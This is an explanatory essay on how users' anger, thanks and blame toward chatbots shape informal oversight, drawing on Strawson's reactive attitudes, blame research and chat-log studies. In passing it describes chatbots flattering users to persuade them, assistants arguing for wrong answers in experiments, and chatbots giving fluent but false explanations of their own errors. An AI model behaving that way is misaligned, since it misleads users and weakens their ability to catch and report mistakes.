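# How Users' Resentment, Gratitude and Blame Toward Chatbots Affect Oversight

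## Blame, gratitude and oversight: the basic ideas

People often respond to chatbots much as they would to a person. They get annoyed at a bad answer, type thanks for a good one, and blame the chatbot when its advice turns out badly. Users also help oversee an AI system after its release by finding errors that testing missed, reporting some of them, and deciding how far to act on its answers. Whether anger, gratitude and blame help or hinder this oversight is largely an empirical question, and researchers have studied parts of it using ideas from moral philosophy and the psychology of advice.

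Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long an online shop gives customers to return a pair of shoes, and it answers thirty days. The limit is fourteen, and the user finds this out too late to get a refund. The user sends an angry message. The chatbot apologizes and recommends writing to the shop's complaints address, saying that shops often make exceptions for new customers. The user now has to decide whether to report the first answer, by pressing a thumbs-down button or writing to the company that runs the chatbot. The user also has to decide whether to believe the second answer, which comes from the same source and sounds just as sure.

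### Reactive attitudes

The user's anger may be one of the feelings that the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, called reactive attitudes. Strawson was writing about people, in a lecture on whether anyone could deserve blame if determinism (roughly, the thesis that prior causes settle everything we do) were true. He began with how much people care about what others feel and intend toward them. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the contempt would make me resent him in a way the accident would not. Similarly, I am grateful to someone who meant to benefit me, but have no such reason to be grateful for a benefit that was a side effect of some other plan.

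A reactive attitude is a feeling that responds to the good will, ill will or indifference someone seems to show. People feel resentment or gratitude over how others treat them, indignation when someone else is mistreated, and guilt over their own conduct toward others. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book on Strawson's lecture, Pamela Hieronymi counts betrayal as a reactive attitude, but not frustration, relief or disappointment. The shoe buyer could be frustrated at losing the money, as people are when a train is cancelled, or could resent the chatbot for not caring whether its answer was right. Observers can't easily tell the two apart, and much of what people call anger at chatbots may be frustration.

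Strawson contrasted two ways of regarding someone. In the participant stance, we treat a person as someone in a relationship with us, whom we can blame, thank and forgive. In the objective stance, we treat the person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", or perhaps to avoid. The objective stance leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but it excludes resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. Strawson thought we can take it for a while even toward an ordinary adult, as an aid to policy or as a rest from the strains of involvement, but we cannot keep it up for long.

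With software, the slide seems to go the other way. Few people would defend taking a participant stance toward a supermarket checkout. Yet in *Rage Against the Machine*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes being incensed by one that kept requiring an attendant, as though the shopper were a thief. Williams was unsure whether such anger was aimed at the machine, its designers or both. That uncertainty matters a good deal for oversight because only the designers can change the machine.

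Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea that lead people to withdraw resentment. Philosophers now usually call them excuses and exemptions. An excuse ("He didn't know", "He was pushed") leads us to accept that this injury showed no ill will, though we still see the agent as someone we could resent. An exemption ("He's only a child") leads us to see the agent himself as an inappropriate target of resentment, temporarily or permanently, and moves us toward the objective stance.

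Both kinds of plea turn up in talk about chatbots. "The shop's website still showed the old returns policy" has the form of an excuse, and "it's only a program that predicts text" has the form of an exemption. Either might calm the shoe buyer down, but they point in different directions afterwards. Someone who accepts the excuse may go on trusting the chatbot as before and put the fault down to the website. Someone who accepts the exemption has nobody left to blame inside the conversation, and has to ask whether the fault lies with the company that built the system or with the person who relied on it without checking. (Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is the kind of thing that could need an excuse in the first place.)

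Strawson wrote that to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that others might properly have resented one's attitude, and partly to repudiate that attitude for the future. To forgive is to accept the repudiation and give up the resentment. Someone who apologizes in this full sense comes close to predicting that they will act differently. That prediction is the useful part for the shoe buyer, but the words "I'm sorry" are weak evidence for it. Experiments on chatbot apologies test, among other things, whether users believe the prediction anyway.

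### Four tasks of user oversight

In law and in most research, "human oversight" means something more formal than what the shoe buyer does. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to give the people assigned to oversight a way to halt the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines oversight as deliberate rather than incidental. Nobody assigns chatbot users to oversee anything, and most of them are using the chatbot for some other purpose. User oversight is the looser oversight they still provide by noticing errors, reporting them, relying on the system only as far as it is reliable, and holding its makers to account.

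The conditions for formal oversight still help in thinking about informal oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts an earlier list of what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. A single user can do little more than close the window or press a button, and often knows less about the topic than the chatbot appears to. Feelings most directly affect self-control and motivation, and could strengthen one while weakening the other. Anger, for example, might motivate a user to complain but impair the judgment needed to make the complaint useful.

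**Noticing errors.** Many people say they check AI output for mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, most often against other sources. But 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or clashed with what they already knew, which misses any error that looks plausible, such as a wrong 30-day return period for shoes. Some respondents also said they had stopped checking as they came to trust the system. Gratitude for a run of good answers might lead users to stop sooner, and resentment after a bad one might lead them to start checking again. But this resentment comes after the user has noticed an error, so it can only help them catch later ones.

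**Reporting them.** Far fewer people do this. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which 38,992, just under 4%, contained any feedback from the user, and much of that feedback was about as detailed as "wrong". Part of the problem is the tools. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI products collect feedback and found forms that were hard to locate, unclearly worded, and designed with little thought for what users would get out of filling them in. *Feedback by Design* also draws on research into feedback between people, according to which we give detailed feedback only when we expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and the social downsides. Anger could make a user more likely to report a problem, but the user might also complain only in the chat.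 The shoe buyer has already typed an angry message there and received an apology, and may feel that the matter is closed. A grateful user, meanwhile, may let small errors pass.

**Calibrating reliance** means relying on the system where it is reliable and holding back where it is not. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 reasoning questions and then had them discuss five with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed some assistants to argue for the right answer every time, some half the time and some never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant was no less persuasive than the always-right one, persuading them 48% of the time compared with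 38%.

This result limits what resentment could do for calibration. Users who never learn that an answer was wrong have nothing to resent, so resentment can only correct reliance where errors come to light. Even then, it is unclear how closely the resentment will match the error. An angry user might distrust the chatbot only on returns policies, which would be sensible, or on everything. Gratitude might likewise lead users to trust the chatbot too broadly, and it is a little worrying that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion in the Jones experiments.

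**Holding someone to account.** Reporting a problem gives a company information, but holding it to account means demanding an answer, through a complaint, a claim for the lost refund, a regulator or the press. To do that, users need some idea of who is responsible, and their ideas vary. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compared different kinds of chatbot apology, about 31% of respondents placed control with the humans behind the AI. That group includes both developers and users, though the distinction between them is central to accountability. Indignation at a company might drive a complaint that inconvenience alone would not. Resentment of the chatbot might do the same if it extends to the people who built it, but if it is directed only at the chatbot, the company is not held to account.

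### Over-reliance, under-reliance and weight of advice

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The shoe buyer over-relied on the thirty-day answer. If the tip about writing to the shop is sound and the buyer angrily ignores it, that is under-reliance, so one user can do both in the same afternoon.

Both terms describe what people do, whereas trust is an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust is only one influence on reliance, alongside others such as saving time and reducing workload. Someone in a hurry may follow a chatbot they distrust. People can also prefer a chatbot's advice without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the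 AI's advice to advice from humans, but donations did not differ between people who had received AI advice, human advice or no advice. So evidence that users like a chatbot more, or resent it less, does not by itself show that they rely on it differently.

Even counting over-reliance takes care. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half counted a person as over-relying whenever the advice was wrong and the person's final answer matched it. That rule includes people who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice, so the advice didn't change their answer. About as many experiments used a stricter method, which considers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. Researchers then check whether the person switched to the advice or kept their answer, and whether that was the right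 decision.

For numerical questions the usual measure is the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and makes a final estimate. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) calls it the most common measure of advice taking and gives the formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant's first estimate is 60, the advice is 80 and the final estimate is 75. The participant moved 15 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

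Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, while those who believed it came from other people moved 30%. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move halfway, but people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way.

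The measure has limits that matter for the study of resentment. It does not show whether the advice was good. If the right answer in the worked example is 82, the participant was right to move and should have moved further, but if it is 58, the same 0.75 is over-reliance. The measure can also give extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 60, advice of 61 and a final answer of 65, the weight is 5. Researchers deal with this by trimming. In one of its analyses, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops rounds where the advice and first estimate are less than five units apart and limits the remaining weights to the range from 0 to 1. Logg's team also reset values outside that range to its nearest end. Trimming is reasonable, but it can hide resentment. If a participant is so annoyed with the adviser that they move from 60 to 55 when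 the advice was 80, their weight is −0.25. Trimming changes it to 0, the same weight as for someone who kept their first estimate.

Weight of advice is also hard to apply to chatbots. It gives clean evidence about a rather artificial task, whereas most chatbot conversations contain no first estimate and no single piece of advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that users accept some parts of an answer and reject others, and that influence builds over many turns.

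### Feeling, wording and judgment

Studies of how people treat chatbots often fail to distinguish between what a user feels, what the user types, and whom the user holds responsible. People type "thanks" out of habit, without feeling grateful. A furious user can write a polite request for a correction. A user who feels little emotion may still conclude that the company is responsible and should pay.

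Philosophers have debated a similar separation in blame between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) first sets aside a merely causal sense of the word, in which a hurricane is to blame for wrecking a harbour. Beyond that sense, some theories treat blame as a judgment about the wrongdoer, others treat it as an emotion such as resentment, and others define it by its function, such as protest. One argument against the judgment theories is that a criminal may recognise that a partner's crime was wrong but not blame him, feeling only admiration for how well he carried it out. People also sometimes blame others they know are not blameworthy, much as a user might swear at a chatbot while knowing that it is software.

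These distinctions affect what an experiment can establish. If researchers tell participants to write to a chatbot politely or rudely, they change the wording but may not change the participants' feelings. If a questionnaire asks how much the chatbot was "to blame" for an error, a high score could reflect resentment, a judgment that the chatbot was at fault, or only the fact that the wrong answer came from the chatbot. A thumbs-down is even harder to interpret, because a user might give one out of anger or calmly, just to get the error fixed.

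## How people come to blame or thank a chatbot

People can be angry at a chatbot without blaming it, just as they can be angry at the weather. Blame, as psychologists use the word, is a judgment about someone who did or caused something bad, and it needs grounds. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, point out that people will accept "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but not "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". People often can't say why they are angry, and this doesn't seem odd, because anger doesn't need grounds.

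### The Path Model of Blame

Malle and colleagues proposed that people arrive at blame by answering a few questions, usually in the same order. They called this the Path Model because the answer about intention sends people down one of two paths:

1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did an agent (a person or a group) cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
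3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Self-defence reduces blame, for example, while a selfish or vengeful motive increases it.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so? People blame the agent only if they think the answer to both is yes.

When people judge whether someone could have prevented a harm, they consider foresight as well as physical ability. Their judgment also depends partly on which alternatives come to mind. In one experiment that Malle and colleagues describe, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the option of putting on seat belts.

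People don't have to work through the list one item at a time. Someone who hears about a school shooting already knows that a person did it, that it was intentional and that nothing could justify it. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the theory, Spellman argues that people may also go through the process in both directions, and more than once, as they imagine what might have happened instead. If so, a user who is already annoyed might blame the chatbot first and then look for something it could have done better. The evidence for the model is uneven. Many studies show that intention and foresight affect blame, but few test obligation directly, because most use stories in which the agent obviously had a duty to prevent the harm.

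In the shoe buyer's case, the first two questions look easy, because a wrong answer that costs someone a refund breaks a norm, and the chatbot produced the answer. The buyer probably doesn't think the chatbot misled them on purpose. A buyer who did think so, perhaps suspecting that the shop had paid for the answer, would ask what the reason was, and keeping customers' money would be a bad one.

More likely, the error looks unintentional, and blame then depends on obligation and capacity. The buyer may well think the chatbot should have got this right, since its purpose is to answer questions. It is harder to say whether it could have. If it could search the web but never opened the shop's returns page, the buyer has grounds for blame. If the page was out of date, the grounds are much weaker, although the chatbot could still have told the buyer to check with the shop. The same questions apply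 to the company that built the chatbot and to the buyer, who could have looked up the policy. People differ in how they divide the blame among the three.

For the second question, the agent has to be of the right kind. Malle and colleagues write that the norm must apply to the agent because of its role or identity, and that the agent must be able to understand and remember norms and change its behaviour intentionally. This is why people don't blame infants. A user who thinks a chatbot lacks these abilities should stop at the second question and be left with frustration. A user who thinks it has them, or who never considers the matter, will go on to the remaining questions.

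### Mind perception

Whether people blame or thank a chatbot depends a good deal on what they take it to be. Psychologists study this as mind perception. They usually measure two parts: how much people think something can act, such as by planning and making decisions (agency), and how much they think it can feel, such as by having emotions (experience).

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether people blame an AI more when they see more of a mind in it. The scenarios came from real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 participants divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who attributed more agency or experience to the AI gave it a larger share of the responsibility.

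That correlation could have other causes, so Joo varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants read about an unnamed program that decided the order in which medical workers got vaccines. Others read about the same program under the name Tay, described as a tall thirty-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. Across this scenario and a similar one about censored news, the human details raised participants' ratings of the AI's fault from 2.4 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. In a final study of 101 people, participants assigned an AI that showed violent videos to a small child 5.8% of the responsibility when it had no name, and 10.2% when it was called Tony, liked playing the guitar and could "make intentional decisions".

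The results all point the same way, but they aren't strong. The last one only just reached significance on a one-sided test, and telling people that an AI makes intentional decisions comes close to telling them that they can blame it. Participants also gave even Tony only about a tenth of the responsibility. The human details did not make participants like or trust the AI any less, which suggests that the details changed judgments about fault without producing much resentment.

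Joo collected the data in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants in the first study rated the AI's capacity for experience at just 1.6 out of 7. A chatbot that talks fluently about its feelings might well score higher today and attract more blame as a result. Research on robots offers some support for this. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai et al., 2023) describes earlier work in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. People also gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had not contributed to the result.

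### Computers as social actors

People may also treat a machine socially without thinking it has a mind. According to the 1990s "computers are social actors" hypothesis, people apply social rules such as politeness and reciprocity to machines they know are machines. In an early experiment, people judged a computer more kindly when the computer itself asked for their opinion of it.

If the hypothesis is right, the shoe buyer can snap at a chatbot without having any theory about chatbots. Its turn-taking and apologies may be enough to trigger habits the buyer learned with people. If asked a minute later, the buyer might sincerely say that software can't deserve blame.

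Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, describe a systematic review that supports the hypothesis that social habits carry over to machines, for systems that give social cues. But knowing that something is a machine seems to make a difference. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people get to know a partner by text. In emotionally engaging conversations, the AI was better than humans at creating closeness, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Social habits may therefore carry over in a weaker form, and some may carry over better than others, since typing "thanks" requires much less of a person than feeling close to someone.

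### Whether a machine seems a suitable target for blame

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, on what makes people blame an AI system, its developer and its user. By "user" they meant the organisation that deployed the system, such as a hospital. They also called their subject "reactive attitudes", a term Strawson used for feelings, but they measured how much blame participants thought each party deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

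The 209 participants in the first study read about Taylor, who applied for a job as a software developer and was turned down by an AI system. Depending on the version, the system gave no explanation or gave one of two reasons, that Taylor lacked experience or that she was a woman. In the second study, 406 people read about an emergency room where a system classed Taylor as non-critical despite symptoms of a heart attack. The researchers also varied the harm, so that after an eight-hour wait Taylor either got medication or died. The third study, with 538 people, added cases of kidney failure and racial discrimination. To make the system seem more autonomous, the researchers also told some participants that it had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This hardly changed participants' views, so the researchers dropped it from the analysis.

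Some scholars hope that explainable AI will help people see which humans are responsible when a system causes harm. In these studies, a plain explanation made no overall difference to how much participants blamed anyone, even though they noticed the explanations and rated those systems as more explainable. But when the explanation was discriminatory, participants blamed the developer more and, to a lesser extent, the organisation using the system. They blamed the machine about as much as before.

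The experiments did not test why, but the Path Model suggests that an explanation affects blame when it changes what people think about someone's reasons, or about what someone should and could have prevented. People learn little about either from hearing that a program took experience into account, but hearing that it took gender into account suggests that the developer allowed something they should have stopped. This would increase blame toward the machine too only if people thought it had motives of its own.

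The severity of the harm had a small effect on how much participants blamed the machine. The best predictor was whether they seemed to regard a machine as a suitable target for blame. The researchers sorted participants' written reasons for their ratings into categories. Of the 993 responses they analysed, 417 stressed the machine's role in the decision or simply said that it was to blame, while 174 rejected the idea of blaming it, for example by writing that "blame cannot be assigned to software". With other factors held constant, blame of the AI was 1.8 points higher in the first group and 1.4 points lower in the second. A statistical model explained 44% of the variation in blame of the AI when it included the categories and 3% when it did not.

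That 44% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers inferred participants' beliefs from their explanations of the same ratings they wanted to predict. Someone who gives the AI a zero and then writes that it cannot be held responsible has more or less answered the same question twice. It would have been better to ask people about blaming machines in general before they read the story. The experimental results avoid this problem, and they fit the idea that people already have a view of machines that the details of a case hardly change. A sentence about how the system learned didn't shift that view, though Joo's name and hobbies shifted blame a little. Perhaps seeming human matters more to people than being autonomous in a technical sense.

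### Politeness and rudeness in real conversations

Participants in these experiments read about discrimination and death, but most chatbot conversations are about more mundane subjects. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. An AI model gave each conversation a single label for the user's tone.

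| Tone | What the label means | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Bare requests or commands, with no response to the answers | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual polite phrases | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending or hostile | 0.9% |
| Deferential | Excessively polite or apologetic | 0.4% |

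The conversations came from the Claude.ai chatbot, on both free and paid plans, and excluded Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. People wanted help with tasks such as software, contracts, coursework, health and creative writing. In 72% of conversations, the user led the work while the AI assisted. A bare request is normal in that setting, as it is in a search engine. Conversations with a companion chatbot could look very different.

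Rudeness was rare even though things often went wrong. About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained some friction, which Shao and colleagues defined broadly as anything that slowed the user's progress, including users' own vague requests. Even if every rude conversation involved friction, they would make up less than 2% of the conversations that did. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, the user actively tried to fix the problem, for example by correcting the AI or supplying missing information. Users evidently often correct the AI without visible anger.

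The exact percentages may be inaccurate. "Blunt" and "neutral" both describe messages without polite phrases, so they are hard to tell apart, and it is safer to say that 93% of conversations were neither noticeably polite nor noticeably hostile. The researchers refined the instructions for each label on just ten conversations from a different dataset, and privacy protections prevented them from checking the labels against the Claude conversations. Each conversation also got only one label, which can hide a single "thanks" or outburst. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies (fewer than 5%), some of which may have been abusive.

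A closer reading of a few conversations found more courtesy. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, coded 30 text chats in which people followed a recipe with an assistant's help. Sixteen users were "hyper-efficient" and typed little more than "next". The other fourteen thanked or praised the assistant at least occasionally, with phrases like "Awesome, thank you". When the assistant apologized, some users replied "no worries" or "that's okay", which has at least the form of forgiveness, a response that Strawson thought belonged to the participant stance. But these users were paid study participants, and the assistant was secretly a person.

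### What makes people thank AI

*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 1,684 people completed a series of text-based tasks with an AI that had no icon, a robot icon or a human face. Participants' politeness, measured from the wording of their messages, declined over time, rose briefly at the start of a second task and then fell again. It also declined faster than in conversations between humans, but this comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the human conversations came from an existing dataset and may have differed in other ways. Mehta and colleagues note that the experiment also used only one AI model, in mid-2024.

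The decline in thanks, with a short recovery at each new task, looks more like etiquette than gratitude. People also tend to greet each other at the start of a meeting and then get down to business. If users were expressing gratitude, they might be expected to thank the AI more as its help added up. However, they may have remained grateful and just stopped typing their thanks.

Human-like cues seem to keep users polite. In the experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, people stayed polite for longer when the AI had a human face. Mehta and colleagues describe a study of 25 students in which those who spoke to ChatGPT aloud used more polite language than those who typed, and rated it as more conscious. That would fit the mind-perception account, but the sample is tiny, and people may simply be more polite when they talk than when they type. The AI's ability may matter too. Elsweiler and colleagues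 cite research in which people were more likely to say they were polite to more advanced AI systems, although self-reports aren't the best evidence of behavior.

People seldom cite gratitude when explaining why they are polite to AI. In a December 2024 survey by the publisher Future, reported by EnterpriseAM, 82% said they were polite to AI because it felt polite, and 18% because they feared that AI might one day hold their manners against them. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, the psychologist Sherry Turkle calls such politeness a sign of respect for oneself, not for the machine. Someone polite for any of these reasons could type "thank you" after a bad answer as easily as after a good one, so developers should be careful about taking thanks as a sign that an answer was right.

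### Why questionnaires and chat logs differ

People blame machines when a questionnaire asks them to, but they type very little to chatbots that looks like blame or gratitude. Part of the gap comes from the questionnaires, which require a number even from participants who have never wondered whether software can be at fault. The format also affects how large the blame looks. In Joo's studies, participants rated the AI's fault at 2 or 3 out of 7 when they judged each party separately, but assigned it no more than about a tenth when they had to divide a fixed total. The harms differ too, and few people will react to a badly formatted spreadsheet as strongly as to a patient's death in a waiting room.

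The two methods also measure different things. Malle and colleagues distinguish blame as a private judgment from blame expressed to others. A questionnaire measures the judgment, while a chat log contains only what the user chose to express. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes how expressing blame can harm the critic, the wrongdoer and the community, which is why communities expect people to have evidence before they accuse anyone. Telling off a chatbot carries almost none of these risks, and Joo suggests that AI systems could become convenient targets for this reason. But it may also achieve little. People blame one another partly to change how they behave, and a user who expects the chatbot to have forgotten everything by tomorrow has little reason to try, especially when correcting the mistake is quicker and gets a better answer.

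The questionnaire experiments are valuable because researchers can change one detail of a story at random and see whether blame changes. But researchers can't learn from them whether participants would have thought about blame without being asked, or whether they felt anything while answering. In the studies by Lima and colleagues, the victim was also a fictional stranger, so any feeling would have been closer to indignation than to resentment.

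Chat logs record what large numbers of people do when nobody is asking them about blame. But the logs contain only what users type, so they miss the user who swears at the screen, closes the window and complains to a friend. The 0.9% of conversations that are rude is therefore not a sound estimate of how often people resent a chatbot. To measure resentment, researchers would have to ask users how they feel and whom they blame just after a real error, then compare the answers with what the users typed and whether they reported the error.

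## Whether a chatbot can deserve resentment or gratitude

Measuring how often users resent chatbots wouldn't show whether chatbots deserve it. Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when its target has the features the emotion responds to, so fear of a dog is fitting if the dog is dangerous. Whether an emotion is useful is a separate question. A child's fear of a harmless dog might keep the child away from a busy road. Similarly, a user who resents a chatbot because of a mistaken belief about what it is might still report an error that a calmer user would have ignored.

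### Whether a chatbot can show ill will

Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *Emotional Alignment*, give the example of a baby who spills juice on a rug. Frustration fits, but resentment doesn't, because the baby can't yet reason about the ethics of what it does. Philosophers who apply Strawson's account to machines have argued that today's AI systems are exempt for a similar reason:

1. Resentment and gratitude fit only someone who can show good or ill will.
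2. Showing good or ill will takes the capacities that members of our moral community ordinarily have. These include feeling reactive attitudes, recognising other people's reactive attitudes as demands for better treatment, and responding to those demands.
3. Today's AI systems imitate these capacities but do not have them.
4. So resentment and gratitude do not fit today's AI systems.

On this view, the shoe buyer can be annoyed about the lost refund, as people are when they bang a knee on a table, and pleased when the chatbot's next answer is right. But it would be a mistake to resent the chatbot's indifference or be grateful for its kindness.

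The same philosophers set two conditions for a machine to be a fitting target of reactive attitudes. People would have to be inclined to respond to it with those attitudes, and it would have to actually have the relevant capacities. Chatbots already partly meet the first condition, since participants in the studies by Lima and colleagues were often willing to blame AI systems. The second is harder to establish because nobody can observe a will directly, in a machine or in another person. We judge other people by their behaviour, but for machines, defenders of the argument recommend a stricter standard that researchers use with octopuses, which is to attribute a human-like capacity only when nothing else would explain the behaviour.

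Chatbots fail this test, but the test may be too strict. A model that has learned from human writing, and that developers have rewarded for sounding considerate, would write "I'm sorry" whether or not it had any regard for the user. A future model that did have such regard would also fail if it had been trained the same way. Octopuses don't raise this problem because they haven't learned from human apologies. What a chatbot writes is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and better evidence would probably have to come from studying how it works internally.

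The appeal to "ordinary" capacities is also complicated because AI systems' capacities might become the ordinary ones if these systems came to take part in most moral decisions. Defenders reply that we wouldn't count children as full members of the moral community just because there were many more of them. That seems right, but it suggests that something other than numbers determines which capacities matter, and defenders need to explain what that is.

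### Character, judgment and regard for others

Once people understand a psychopath's condition, they can stop resenting him but still find him contemptible. The philosopher David Shoemaker explains such mixed reactions by separating three senses of responsibility. Defenders of the objective stance toward AI have used his distinction to argue that current systems are exempt from responsibility in all three senses.

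| Sense of responsibility | What people assess | Typical feelings | Why a machine is supposed to be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Someone's character | Admiration, disdain | It cares about nothing, and any values it seems to have come from its makers |
| Answerability | Someone's judgment | Pride, regret | It can explain how it reached an output, but cannot justify a decision |
| Accountability | Someone's regard for others | Resentment, indignation | It cannot weigh other people's interests or take up their perspective |

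The claim about character is open to doubt. Williams, on the Blog of the APA, discusses anger at what a machine seems to value rather than anger at machines that break down. LinkedIn sends so many notifications, and makes them so tedious to switch off, that Williams feels manipulated, although the app is working as intended. A chatbot that consistently flatters people also has a stable tendency, and it seems natural to call that a fault in the chatbot. The tendency could still be the chatbot's own even though it came from the designers, just as people's values are their own even though many came from their parents. A stronger objection is that nothing matters to the chatbot, so its flattery doesn't express anything it cares about. This objection is especially important for philosophers who think attributability is the only kind of blameworthiness.

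Defenders made the claim about judgment before ChatGPT existed, and it now needs more support. Someone who asks a chatbot why it gave thirty days as the limit will probably get a fluent reason, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the answer. A chatbot might, for example, cite the shop's website without having opened it. Defenders did foresee that companies might design systems to give explanations that satisfy users and gloss over design problems. If so, a user who accepts the chatbot's own account of its error could be easier to dissuade from pursuing the matter than one who asks the company.

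Accountability bears most directly on resentment. If a phone crashes just as its owner is about to buy running shoes at a discount, it makes sense for the owner to be angry about missing the offer. But resenting the phone would also involve demanding that it take notice of what it has done, which it can't do. The case is less clear when a chatbot causes a buyer to lose a refund, because the buyer can tell it about the loss and its next message will take the loss into account. Sceptics would say that the chatbot writes about the buyer's interests without giving them any weight. But it is hard to say how the two would differ in a system that reliably acted as though those interests mattered.

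The shoe buyer's resentment is also open to a simpler objection. A human shop assistant who honestly believed that the limit was thirty days would have an excuse. Resentment would be justified only if the assistant had been careless, perhaps by guessing when the policy was easy to look up. Many chatbot errors therefore wouldn't merit resentment even if chatbots were people.

### Whether a fitting target has to be conscious

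Much of this disagreement depends on whether regard for others has to involve feeling. Antill (2024) argues in *Robots and reactive attitudes* that sophisticated AI systems could be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes, such as love, even if they were not conscious. The philosopher Jen Semler makes a similar argument about moral agency in a paper summarized in MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*. Semler holds that moral agency's core capacities are action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and that a system could have all of them without being conscious.

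When we resent someone, we are responding to how little weight they gave our interests. If giving weight to interests just means understanding them and letting them guide what one does, a system could do it, or fail to do it, without feeling anything. It could then be appropriate to resent an unconscious machine.

Opponents, including some who start from Strawson, think this leaves out part of what resentful people demand. People who resent a wrong usually want the wrongdoer to feel bad about it as well as to behave better. A machine that could change its behaviour but not feel remorse could never fully meet that demand. The objection is more convincing for resentment than for gratitude, because we don't usually need the people we thank to feel anything afterwards. But we may still want their help to have come from caring about us, and it's unclear whether caring requires feeling.

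Antill's example of love also doesn't settle much about blame. Strawson thought some kinds of love were possible even in the objective stance, so someone could accept that love for a machine might be fitting and still deny that resentment could be. Antill writes mainly about what future AI could be like, though the argument has consequences for current systems too.

### What blaming a chatbot would be for

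Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask whether it makes sense to blame AI systems, and treat this as separate from whether the systems are blameworthy. They consider only systems that are agents in a minimal sense, with something like beliefs and goals and the ability to act on them, and they assume that many existing systems qualify. Their argument is as follows:

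1. Blame does several valuable things for people.
2. If blame would still do enough of them when people aimed it at a new kind of target, then people have some reason to blame targets of that kind, although other reasons may outweigh it.
3. Blame would still do enough of them when people aimed it at AI systems.
4. So people have some reason to blame AI systems.

Most of the paper defends the claim that blame would still do enough. Altehenger and Menges accept that blame probably couldn't give an AI system what it deserves, since current systems plausibly can't suffer, but they also doubt that making the guilty suffer is valuable. Blame might change a system's behaviour, either because a human supervisor reviews the complaints and alters the system or because the system learns from them. In some ways this could be easier than changing a person's behaviour, since a person might accept the criticism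 and then give in to temptation, or start blaming the critic.

Other benefits of blame don't depend on how its target reacts. People still condemn long-dead slaveholders in conversation, which helps them work out how they should act themselves. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. A pedestrian who condemns the car is standing up for their own safety and showing their values to bystanders. If a robot waiter served white customers before everyone else, someone who objected on the spot would show solidarity with the customers it passed over.

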